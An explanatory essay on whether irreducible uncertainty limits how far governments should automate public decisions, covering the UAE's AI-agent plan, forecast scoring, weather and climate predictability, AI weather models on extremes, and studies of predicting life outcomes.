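# Uncertainty and the limits of automated public decisions

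## Public decisions, degrees of automation and the argument from uncertainty

Governments have long used computers to process taxes, permits and benefit claims. AI systems can now also assess an application, recommend an answer and, if officials allow it, issue that answer before anyone has read the file. How far governments should automate decisions depends partly on cost, law and security, but also on uncertainty. Some facts about storms, economies and people's lives will stay unknown until after a decision is due, however good data and models become. Some people argue that this is a reason to keep public decisions, meaning those that carry the authority of the state, under human judgement and democratic debate.

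### The plan of the United Arab Emirates

On 23 April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would run on AI agents within two years. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions with limited supervision. *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government would redesign its policies and procedures around the technology and assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopted it. Sheikh Mohammed wrote on social media that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", as quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*. Yet the same announcement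 also described AI as a partner that would "support decisions", which is a much smaller claim than saying it would make them.

The first agents, which the government launched in May, were closer to the smaller claim. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes four: a procurement agent that supports purchasing teams, a tax agent that helps to verify and review data, a customer-service agent that finds information for staff, and an agent that manages IT services and assists technicians.

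Officials have since put more weight on human leadership. WAM's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) reports that by August the project had a core principle, "human leads, AI enables", which was presented at a workshop on using AI in policy formulation, foresight and decision-making. In September the Cabinet launched 32 AI advisers that analyse policies and legislation and make recommendations to ministers. Emirati specialists in a national training programme said that these advisers would not replace ministerial judgement, according to WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), though one of them expected AI to move from supporting decisions to helping carry them out. The Cabinet had also approved a system "to issue decisions, within a governed framework", with support from AI agents and the new advisers, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers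 to support government decision-making* (2026). It is unclear from that wording how much a minister would still do.

Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, set the clearest limit at a panel in Dubai on 14 October. He said that no agent may make a decision that could affect a person's livelihood, "especially at this point, because we don't know the true capabilities of technology" (Khaleej Times, *'No $ sign on human life'*, 2026). His officials had mapped all government services and judged that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI, and that in the other 30% the risk of a mistake was too high to consider it. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services* adds that every federal agent must connect to a central system that logs its actions, and that both people and other AI systems audit the logs. It also reports that the institution that deploys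 an agent answers for any harm to a citizen.

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. The 50% target remained, but its wording was softer. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the government is to move to models "supported by Agentic AI". The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) describes the same strategy as one for "assistive AI", which may only reflect a different translation. The strategy also aims to halve the time government operations take and improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%.

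The Cabinet also reviewed the launch of Mira, an AI assistant through which the public will deal with federal bodies from March 2027. Its first uses include work permits, which brings the plan close to Al Olama's red line, since a foreign worker who loses a permit may lose the right to earn a living. The plan is compatible with that line if Mira handles the paperwork and an official decides every refusal. This reading is plausible, but it is an inference.

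### Case decisions, rules and policy choices

Whether an agent "decides" anything important depends on the kind of decision it makes. A case decision concerns one person or event, such as a passport application, a benefit claim or an order to evacuate a particular town. A rule is an instruction that officials or legislators fix in advance and apply to many cases. A policy choice settles which goals the state will pursue, or which rules will serve them.

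The UAE's housing support shows how the kinds of decision fit together. The Sheikh Zayed Housing Programme has issued more than 75,000 support decisions since 1999, worth over AED 54 billion, according to WAM. Each is a case decision, worth roughly AED 720,000 on average, made under rules about who qualifies and on what terms. Those rules rest on policy choices, including the choices to spend public money on housing at all and to help older borrowers, for whom the programme set up an insurance pool against death and total disability.

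Rules and policy choices affect more people than any single case decision, and a mistake in them is repeated across cases. Case decisions are difficult in a different way, because a rule that works well overall can still treat an unusual household badly. The boundary between these kinds of decision can also shift without anyone intending it. A system that learns from past files how to sort applicants may arrive at a threshold that no official wrote down, and so in practice make a rule while seeming only to decide cases.

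### From decision support to full automation

Automation comes in degrees. The mildest is decision support, in which a system advises and a person decides. The UAE's 32 Cabinet advisers, as officials describe them, are of this kind. In a stronger form, the system prepares a complete decision that takes effect only when a person approves it. Banks have a similar practice called "maker and checker", in which one employee enters a payment and another must release it. Gulf News reported that Al Olama compared the planned permissions for government agents to this practice.

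A system is even more automated if its decisions take effect unless someone objects within a set time. An official who looks at a case and lets it pass has judged it. But if the time runs out before anyone reads the case, that case is fully automated, because the system decides and acts without a person judging the matter before the decision takes effect.

Human review, in which a person with the power to change a system's output examines it, can come before a decision takes effect or long after. A later audit can correct a wrong decision but can't undo the harm it has already caused. If a system wrongly refuses a family's housing application in January and an auditor reverses the refusal in March, the family has gone without a home in the meantime. Some legal systems already restrict decisions on individual cases made without human judgment, partly because automated benefit systems have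 caused public scandals.

Kinds of decision and degrees of automation vary independently. The table applies both to an imaginary housing programme.

| | Decision support | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Case decision | The system estimates each household's risk of arrears; an official grants or refuses the loan | The system grants or refuses, and no official reads the file first |
| Rule | The system models the effects of several income limits; officials set one | The system sets the limit and adjusts it as results come in |
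| Policy choice | The system compares spending plans; ministers and parliament choose | The system sets the goals and divides the budget |

A figure such as 50% does not distinguish between these cells. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the lender Reem Finance, made the same point in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*. He thought the target achievable if it includes services that AI merely assists, especially simple, high-volume ones, but he saw trust, governance and accountability as obstacles to autonomous decisions in complex areas. Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, advised governments to decide in advance which decisions a system may take alone, which need human review and which people must lead. The UAE's public statements suggest that it has begun to sort decisions this way. Ministers have named only low-risk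 services, such as passport renewal, as fit for autonomy, so the plan is not yet evidence that any state has handed over decisions with serious consequences.

### Probability forecasts, calibration and the Brier score

The UAE's accuracy target has a clear meaning for passports, because an applicant either meets the conditions or does not, and a checker can find out which. Many other decisions depend on something that nobody can check in time, such as whether a river will flood a town tomorrow or whether a family will keep up its repayments for twenty years. For these decisions, the useful input is a probability, and one outcome can seldom prove a probability right or wrong. If a forecaster puts the chance of a flood at 30% and the town stays dry, the forecast may still have been good.

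Forecasters therefore judge probabilities over many cases. One test is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time, events forecast at 80% happen about 80% of the time, and so on for every probability. Another test is the Brier score, which takes its name from the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

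Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given in case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose a housing office lends to 1,000 households and 200 of them will fall behind on repayments. A forecaster who knows only the overall rate gives every household a 20% risk. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.8², or 0.64, for each of the 200 households that fall behind, and 0.2², or 0.04, for each of the 800 that repay. The total is 128 + 32 = 160, so the average over 1,000 households is 0.16.

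A better-informed forecaster correctly sorts the households into two halves, one with a 10% risk of falling behind and one with a 30% risk. In the low-risk half, 50 households fall behind and 450 repay, which gives 50 × 0.81 + 450 × 0.01 = 45. In the high-risk half, 150 fall behind and 350 repay, which gives 150 × 0.49 + 350 × 0.09 = 105. The total is 150 across 1,000 households, so the score falls to 0.15.

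Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the one who gives everybody 20% has told the office nothing about any particular household. A claim that a system is "well calibrated" should therefore not impress a minister much on its own. The sorted forecast is more informative, though its advantage is only 0.01. An office that refuses all 500 households in the high-risk half avoids 150 cases of arrears but turns away 350 families who would have repaid. Another 50 borrowers in the low-risk half will still fall behind.

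More information, such as employment records or a longer credit history, might divide the groups further by separating some of the future defaulters from the rest, and the score would drop again. But the office may eventually have used everything it could learn before the loan is due, when some borrowers have yet to fall ill, divorce or be made redundant. The remaining uncertainty is irreducible, which means that no data or model obtainable before the decision is due would remove it.

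### The argument in four premises

The argument from uncertainty starts from that remainder.

1. Some uncertainty about the systems that public decisions act on is irreducible.
2. Where it remains, evidence alone does not fix the decision, and someone must choose which errors to risk.
3. That choice belongs to accountable people and public debate, which can also correct mistakes.
4. Full automation takes the choice from them.

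If all four hold, a government has a reason not to automate such decisions fully, and newer models will not remove that reason. Al Olama's case for his red line is different because it appeals to ignorance about the technology, which testing and experience may reduce, and his phrase "at this point" leaves room for that. The argument from uncertainty appeals to ignorance about the world on which the technology acts. How much of that ignorance is irreducible is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a river and a labour market.

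In the housing example, the office must still choose whether to lend, even if its forecast of 30% is correct. An official who cares most about public money may refuse, while one who cares most about families without homes may lend, and the two can agree on every number. They disagree over a value judgement, which is a judgement of what matters and how much, including which errors are worse and who should bear them. Al Olama's own sorting of services contains a value judgement. He said that in 30% of services the risk of a mistake exceeds the government's "tolerance", and although his officials could try to estimate that risk, they had to choose how much of it to tolerate.

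The claim that this choice should belong to accountable people and public debate is moral and political, and better forecasting data could not establish it. Its defenders appeal to accountability, meaning that someone must answer for the outcome, and to contestability, meaning that those affected can in practice challenge a decision or rule and get it changed. They also see a practical benefit, because people who can complain, campaign and vote may expose errors that the original decision-makers missed.

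Full automation removes more human choice in some cases than in others. If parliament sets the highest risk at which the office may lend, and a system applies that limit to each file, elected people have chosen which errors to risk, although nobody weighs the circumstances of the household concerned. If the system also sets the limit, elected people no longer make that choice. The argument is therefore stronger against automating rules and policy choices than against automating cases under a rule that people have debated and can change. It does not apply to decision support, at least while the person who receives the advice actually makes the decision.

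Critics reply that people face the same uncertainty as machines, so it cannot count against machines alone. AI now forecasts about as well as the best human forecasters, and these critics argue that insisting on human judgement makes decisions less accurate and may lead to deaths. Some critics hold that uncertainty can favour automatic rules, because citizens can predict what a fixed rule will do and officials cannot bend it under pressure. Others doubt that people must make the value judgements, since an AI that matched or exceeded skilled analysts might also work out what citizens care about and weigh one error against another better than ministers or voters do.

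## Uncertainty that more data cannot remove: physical systems

The first premise is that better data and models will never remove all uncertainty about the systems on which public decisions act. The claim is older than today's AI. In *The Inescapability of Uncertainty*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2016) were confident that neither better algorithms nor more data would eliminate uncertainty. They pointed out that every prediction algorithm rests on assumptions, often that the future will resemble the past, and that these assumptions rarely match reality exactly. But most of their examples came from markets, elections and courts. Storms, earthquakes and the climate follow physical laws that scientists understand fairly well, so it is less obvious why uncertainty about them should be permanent.

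### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk" from "uncertainty", two words that people often use interchangeably. He used "risk" for situations in which someone can work out the odds, either by reasoning, as with dice, or by counting many similar cases. A champagne maker cannot predict which bottles will burst in the cellar but knows from experience roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that there are no similar cases to count. The British economist John Maynard Keynes made much the same distinction in 1937. He did not consider roulette uncertain in this sense, and he called even the weather "only moderately uncertain". He wrote "We simply do not know" about matters he considered truly uncertain, such as the prospect of a European war and the price of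 copper twenty years ahead.

Critics of this distinction, among them the American statistician Leonard Savage, hold that people can always attach a probability to an event, because their willingness to bet reveals one. If a minister would pay 20 dirhams but not 30 for a ticket worth 100 in the event of war, the minister puts the chance between 20% and 30%. This is true, but the number describes the minister's belief. A colleague with the same information might bet as if the chance were 60%, and they would have no record of similar cases to show who was right. Researchers who study long-term planning use the term "deep uncertainty" when the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or even the list of possible outcomes.

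Statisticians also distinguish chance from ignorance. Before a referee tosses a coin, the result is a matter of chance. Once the coin lies under the referee's hand, the result is fixed and the players just don't know it, although they would give the same odds as before. More data can remove ignorance, but a coin toss is a poor example of chance that data cannot remove, because a good enough observer could have predicted how the coin would land.

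### Three meanings of "irreducible"

A tossed coin obeys Newton's laws. The American statistician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues had a machine built that launches a coin the same way every time, and a coin that starts heads up in it always lands heads up. An ordinary toss is therefore uncertain because people don't know the coin's speed and spin. They can remove that uncertainty in principle and, in a laboratory, in practice, but a team captain who must call before the toss cannot measure the speed and spin in time.

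On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when an atom of caesium-137 will decay, so no instrument could predict it. This uncertainty hardly matters to a government that stores nuclear waste, because a gram of caesium-137 contains about 4 × 10²¹ atoms, and almost exactly half of them will decay in about 30 years.

Nobody knows whether earthquakes are unpredictable in principle. A fault ruptures when the stress on it exceeds its strength, but this happens kilometres underground, where scientists cannot measure either quantity in enough detail. They have never reliably predicted the date, place and size of a large earthquake, so for now the uncertainty is irreducible in practice. They can still estimate probabilities over longer periods. The US Geological Survey estimated a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the San Francisco Bay area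 between 2014 and 2043. That estimate is a good reason for strict building codes, but it does not help officials decide whether to evacuate a hospital on a particular night.

The argument from uncertainty depends only on the weakest of these claims, that decision-makers cannot get the missing facts before the decision is due. This claim is easier to establish than a limit in principle, but it may not stay true, because a new instrument or a better model could provide the facts sooner.

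### How small errors grow

Weather is the best-studied example of a physical system that people can forecast for a while and then cannot. A forecast begins with an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere, which a computer moves forward in small steps. The estimate always contains some error, because instruments are imperfect and leave gaps between them. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, two nearly identical starting states drift apart, and at first the gap between them grows exponentially. If the initial error is e₀ and errors double every T days, then

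error after t days = e₀ × 2^(t/T)

If a forecast's error starts at e₀ and doubles every T days, it reaches E, the size at which the forecast stops being useful, after T × log₂(E/e₀) days. Suppose that errors double every two days and that a forecast is useless once its error is 32 times the initial one. That takes five doublings, or 10 days. If forecasters measure the starting state ten times more accurately, the error must first grow tenfold to reach its old starting size, which takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. The improvement therefore adds about 6.6 days of useful forecast, and a further tenfold improvement adds another 6.6.

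Measuring a hundred times more accurately extends the forecast only a little. But if errors of every size doubled at the same rate, forecasters could still predict as far ahead as they liked by measuring accurately enough.

In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there may be a final limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, because errors grow much faster in small features of the atmosphere than in large ones. An error in the position of a single cloud can spoil the forecast of that cloud within an hour. The error then spreads to the surrounding storm, and from there to larger weather systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error takes 7 days to spread from regional weather systems to the pattern over a whole continent, 3.5 days to spread from clusters of thunderstorms to regional systems, and 1.75 days to spread from single storms to clusters, with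 the time continuing to halve at each smaller scale. Forecasters who measure everything perfectly except the regional systems and anything smaller can predict the continental pattern 7 days ahead. Perfect measurements of the regional systems extend this to 10.5 days, and adding the clusters extends it to 12.25. The total gets closer to 14 days but never exceeds it, however small the features they measure.

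Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that in simulations that solve the equations of physics, the tiniest differences between starting states grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so making those differences even smaller helps less and less. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

The two-week limit is less certain than the mechanism behind it. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to Jule Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes, and he later accepted that it was unsuitable for calculating the limit. More complete simulations have since raised the estimate slightly. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found that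 cutting today's initial errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other simulations give a limit of about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

### What AI weather models have changed

AI weather models such as GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, use about 40 years of past weather to learn how the atmosphere tends to change over the next few hours or the next day, instead of solving the equations of physics. They build longer forecasts by repeating this short-range prediction. They now match or beat the best physics-based models on many standard measures, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

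This success shows the risk of declaring limits too early. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an earlier estimate that skilful forecasting from past data would need about 10³⁰ years of records. It assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely resembled today and see what happened next. Neural networks learn a general rule instead, and need vastly less data. The estimate therefore applied only to one method, and did not prove that weather forecasts must rest on physics.

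Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. For each of 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, they ran a forecast from the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere. They compared the forecast with the weather that followed, calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. The changes were on average no bigger than the usual errors in such reconstructions, but they reduced the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used greater numerical precision and a longer period. Those forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill for 33 days.

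No forecaster could have issued these forecasts, because the method uses the weather it is meant to predict. Vonich and Hakim claim only that some starting states lead to good month-long forecasts, which they take as a sign that the atmosphere is predictable at large scales for at least that long. But the altered starting states might instead be compensating for flaws in GraphCast. When they fed the same states into Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

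A follow-up by Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, makes the compensating explanation harder to dismiss. They adjusted GraphCast itself, without changing the starting state, for 36 dates in 2017. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted only the starting state. If either change fits the past about equally well, we can't tell from a good fit whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The error reduction in GraphCast from changing the starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%, while the reduction in Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. Some of the correction therefore carries over to a different model and may be real, but much of it was specific to GraphCast. In a last experiment,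 they gave GraphCast a separate adjustment for each day of the forecast. This cut the error by 87%, but a method this flexible may partly have fitted the model to the particular weather of those ten days. Because they cannot separate real correction from this overfitting, they are now less certain of their earlier interpretation of the 30-day forecasts.

Such a model may also be unable to test Lorenz's limit at all. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors, and *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same weakness in four more recent AI models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. They tested this explanation on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, using 12 neural networks of the same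 basic design. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data came close to reproducing it, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off: the version that uses one-day steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps showed much faster error growth and was useful for only 2 days.

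Vonich and Hakim suggest that AI models may lack the butterfly effect because small errors have little influence on large weather patterns in the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the networks learn the average influence of small processes without reproducing the errors those processes create. Their experiment supports this explanation, because the networks forecast well without the fast variables, which the researchers knew mattered in their artificial atmosphere. The absence of rapid error growth in a model therefore cannot show that it is absent from the real atmosphere. AI has clearly improved everyday forecasts, but it has not yet shown that the two-week limit is wrong.

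### Storms and heat outside the record

Forecasts can also fail when the weather does something absent from the model's training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, studied this by training 25 versions of FourCastNet, another AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. Some versions used all the data. For others, the researchers removed every tropical storm of roughly Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale, either worldwide or in one ocean. For a control group, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept all the strong storms. They then tested the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

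All the versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well. But those trained without any strong storms failed on Category 5 storms, and predicted that storms already strong at the start of the forecast would weaken. For Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day in 2023, these versions forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output showed that the forecast was wrong. The control group did well, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure. Versions trained without strong storms from only one ocean also did much better in that ocean, because they could apply what they had learned from the others. In the western Pacific, they matched the fully trained versions on 3 of 13 storms.

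Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for the same weakness in models trained in the normal way. They collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which temperature or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month. They counted 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, although one heatwave can produce many records in neighbouring places. Across all weather, most of the AI models forecast temperature better than the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In the record-breaking cases, the ECMWF model did better at almost every lead time, and the AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken.

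Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast, and their developers trained them to minimize average squared error. A model does best under that rule by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes, so it will understate extremes even if it has learned a great deal about them. They argue that a fair test compares ensembles, which are sets of many forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome.

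Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one over land in 2022. In forecasts three days ahead, the AI ensembles improved the Brier score for record heat by 24% and 21%. Their probabilities were also close to calibrated, whereas records happened about one and a half times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the better AI ensemble. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) also found that, across 178 tropical cyclones, two operational AI systems had a larger advantage over ECMWF's ensemble near the cyclones than over the globe as a whole. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models too.

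The objection is strong, though the evidence for heat covers a single year and a quantity that varies smoothly from place to place. The result also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Two standard reconstructions of the weather of 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, and they agree on only 317,268. The AI ensembles lose most of their advantage when checked against one of these reconstructions. They regain part of it when checked against 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the station records were still hotter than anything in the AI ensembles. To judge how well a system forecasts record heat, an official must first establish which records were broken, and that is partly uncertain.

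The success on heat records also does not resolve the problem that Sun and colleagues raise. A heat record may beat the old one by a fraction of a degree, while a Category 5 storm is far beyond anything in training data that stops at Category 2. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still have trouble extrapolating. This is a gap in knowledge that better training or a combination with physics may reduce. Until then, it is dangerous in any system that issues warnings without a person checking them, because the output can look normal even when its error is largest.

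### The parts of climate uncertainty

Climate projections can extend decades ahead, far beyond any weather forecast, because they concern averages, such as the typical summer temperature of the 2050s. In 2009 the climate scientists Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton published a way to divide the uncertainty in these projections into three parts. They took results from 15 climate models, run under three scenarios for future emissions, and fitted a smooth curve to each run. Deviations from the curve measured natural variability. The spread between models under the same scenario measured disagreement about how the climate works, and the differences between the scenarios' average results measured uncertainty about emissions.

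The contribution of each source of uncertainty changes with time. For global temperature, natural variability matters most in the first years, differences between models are important in the middle of the period, and emissions matter most by the end of the century. In a single region, natural variability is larger and remains important for longer. Hawkins and Sutton found that most of the uncertainty in regional temperatures over the next few decades came from differences between models and, to a lesser extent, natural variability, and that climate science could potentially reduce both.

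Each part is uncertain for a different reason. Natural variability comes from chaos in the atmosphere and oceans. Good ocean measurements may help to forecast it some years ahead, but nobody can say whether 2045 will be an El Niño year, when warm water in the Pacific disturbs weather around the world. The models differ because scientists do not fully understand some processes, such as how clouds respond to warming, and research can reduce this uncertainty. Emissions depend on what governments, companies and households will do, and there are no similar centuries from which to estimate the odds. For this reason, the scenarios that Hawkins and Sutton used came without probabilities, and people who disagree about future politics will disagree about which scenario is likely. This is deep uncertainty, but it comes from human behaviour rather than the physics.

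### Probabilities beyond the limit

The first premise is therefore true of physical systems, but people sometimes draw stronger conclusions from it than it supports. A forecaster who cannot say whether it will rain in Dubai on a given day next January can still say how often it rains there in January, and that it rains more often than in July. Because chaos rules out the forecast for the day but not the odds, it is a source of risk in Knight's sense and seldom of uncertainty. An automated system can use those odds as readily as an official can. Chaos also gives the official no advantage, since intuition cannot predict further ahead than the physics allows.

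Odds based on past records become less reliable when conditions change. If a region warms, a flood that used to come once a century may come every thirty years, and engineers who rely on the old records will build too low. They can correct for this with a climate model, but they must then choose a model and decide what future emissions to assume.

For this reason, physical uncertainty affects some public decisions far more than others. If a city must decide whether to close a bridge tonight because of high winds, it can rely on good forecasts, and the remaining uncertainty is small and measurable. If the same city is setting wind and flood standards for a bridge that must stand until 2100, better weather forecasts will not help much, and it cannot get agreed probabilities for everything that matters. On the evidence from physics alone, the argument from uncertainty is strongest for rules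 and policy choices with distant effects, and weakest for urgent decisions about individual cases, which governments are most tempted to automate.

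## Why individual lives and social reactions are hard to predict

Public decisions also affect people, and forecasts about people go wrong for reasons unrelated to atmospheric chaos. The forecaster may lack the facts that matter most about a person's life. Unlike storms, people may also change their behavior when they learn of a forecast or a rule.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Sociologists have followed several thousand families in large US cities since the birth of a child around 2000, deliberately including many unmarried parents. They collected data from parents, and later also from teachers and the children, at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. In 2017, before outside researchers could see the data from age 15, the organisers used that data for a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Measuring the predictability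 of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

Each team received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years until the child was 9. It also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict them for the other half. The outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance ("grit"), eviction, material hardship, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. The organisers hid the final test answers until the contest ended, so no team could adjust its model to fit them. In total, 160 teams submitted valid entries, and many used machine learning.

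The organisers scored the entries with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9.

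The teams' methods varied widely, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth. The teams also tended to be wrong about the same families, such as those that had experienced an eviction or a layoff, and those whose child had unusually high or low grades. This suggests that the difficulty came from the data or the families' lives rather than any one team's technique. The task was easier than a real forecast because the teams could learn from children who had already turned 15 in the same years, while a government agency would have to learn from an older generation.

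For yes-or-no outcomes, R² compares two Brier scores. In the housing example, the forecaster who gave every household a 20% risk of arrears scored 0.16, and the one who correctly sorted households into groups with 10% and 30% risks scored 0.15. The better forecaster's R² is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.16, or about 0.06. So a model can score as low as those in the Challenge and still find a group with three times the risk of another. Such a model may help an office choose whom to visit first, but it is a poor basis for refusing anyone a loan. Scores for different events are also hard to compare, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) points out, because the events were not equally common. About 21% of the carers in the training data had lost a job, but only 6% of the households had been evicted.

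### Where the errors came from

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They chose many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. The main interviewer did not know the child's actual or predicted grades, and so could not steer the conversation towards an explanation.

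They divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

expected error = variation among people whose data are identical + error in estimating the average for those people

They call the variation "irreducible error", because no method of learning from the same variables can remove it, and they call the rest "learning error". Their category is broader than irreducible uncertainty in the argument about public decisions, because researchers could reduce some of this variation by collecting different variables in time.

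The interviews show that a survey at age 9 could have recorded some of what the predictions missed, but not events that happened later. Bella had a settled early childhood, but after the survey her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella later left school. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but reported 1.75. In the one term that counted, he had attended his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. No survey at age 9 could have recorded either event. Lola reported 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04, and one likely reason was help that a survey could have recorded. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents had helped her enrol in a better school. Hennessey averaged 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71. At age 9 she had said that she was "not very close" to her mother, but this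 was the lowest answer available, and she had no way to report that they fought physically.

The uncertainty in Bella's and Charles's cases was irreducible only for a decision that had to be made when they were nine. A school that checks on its pupils every term could have learned within weeks that Bella's father had died. An agency can therefore avoid some of this uncertainty by making shorter commitments and reviewing them, unless the decision is hard to reverse, such as placing a child for adoption.

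More data would help less than it might seem. Data on more families would let a model estimate averages better, but it wouldn't reduce the variation among people with identical data. Adding variables would mean fewer people had identical data, but the model would have more to learn from the same number of families. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who narrows the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and lets the model consider each variable alone and each pair. The model would then have to estimate 500,500 quantities, and the teams had only 2,121 families to learn from.

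### What low scores can establish

Sara McLanahan, the sociologist who led the family study, told Princeton SPIA (2020), her university's school of public affairs, that either luck played a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories were missing important variables. She thought it was too early to know which. A review, *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), gives more weight to luck. It argues that many random shocks go unobserved in the long gap between data and outcome, and that these shocks lower the theoretical limit on how accurate predictions can be.

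Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, think the scores cannot establish that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. A researcher would first have to show that the best models came close to the best possible use of the variables, and that missing or badly measured variables did not cause the errors. The Challenge met neither condition, since 4,242 families are few for 12,942 variables and the interviews revealed facts that the survey had missed. The families were also poorer and less secure than most Americans, and adolescence is a volatile age. In another study, a model of hourly wages for people in their forties reached an R² of 0.53. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept only the narrower claim that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, particularly for young people and marginalised groups.

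A much broader test on the same families supports the narrower claim. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models to predict each of 484 outcomes at age 15. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were far more predictable, including whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Complex models improved R² over a single-variable model by only 0.01 for the median outcome, and by a median of 0.06 even among the most predictable tenth.

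The outcomes near the top of this list change slowly or depend closely on their earlier values. A child's sex and height at 9 predict height at 15 about as well as thousands of variables do. An agency may therefore have a usable forecast of which families will still be poor in a few years, but probably not of which ones will face eviction.

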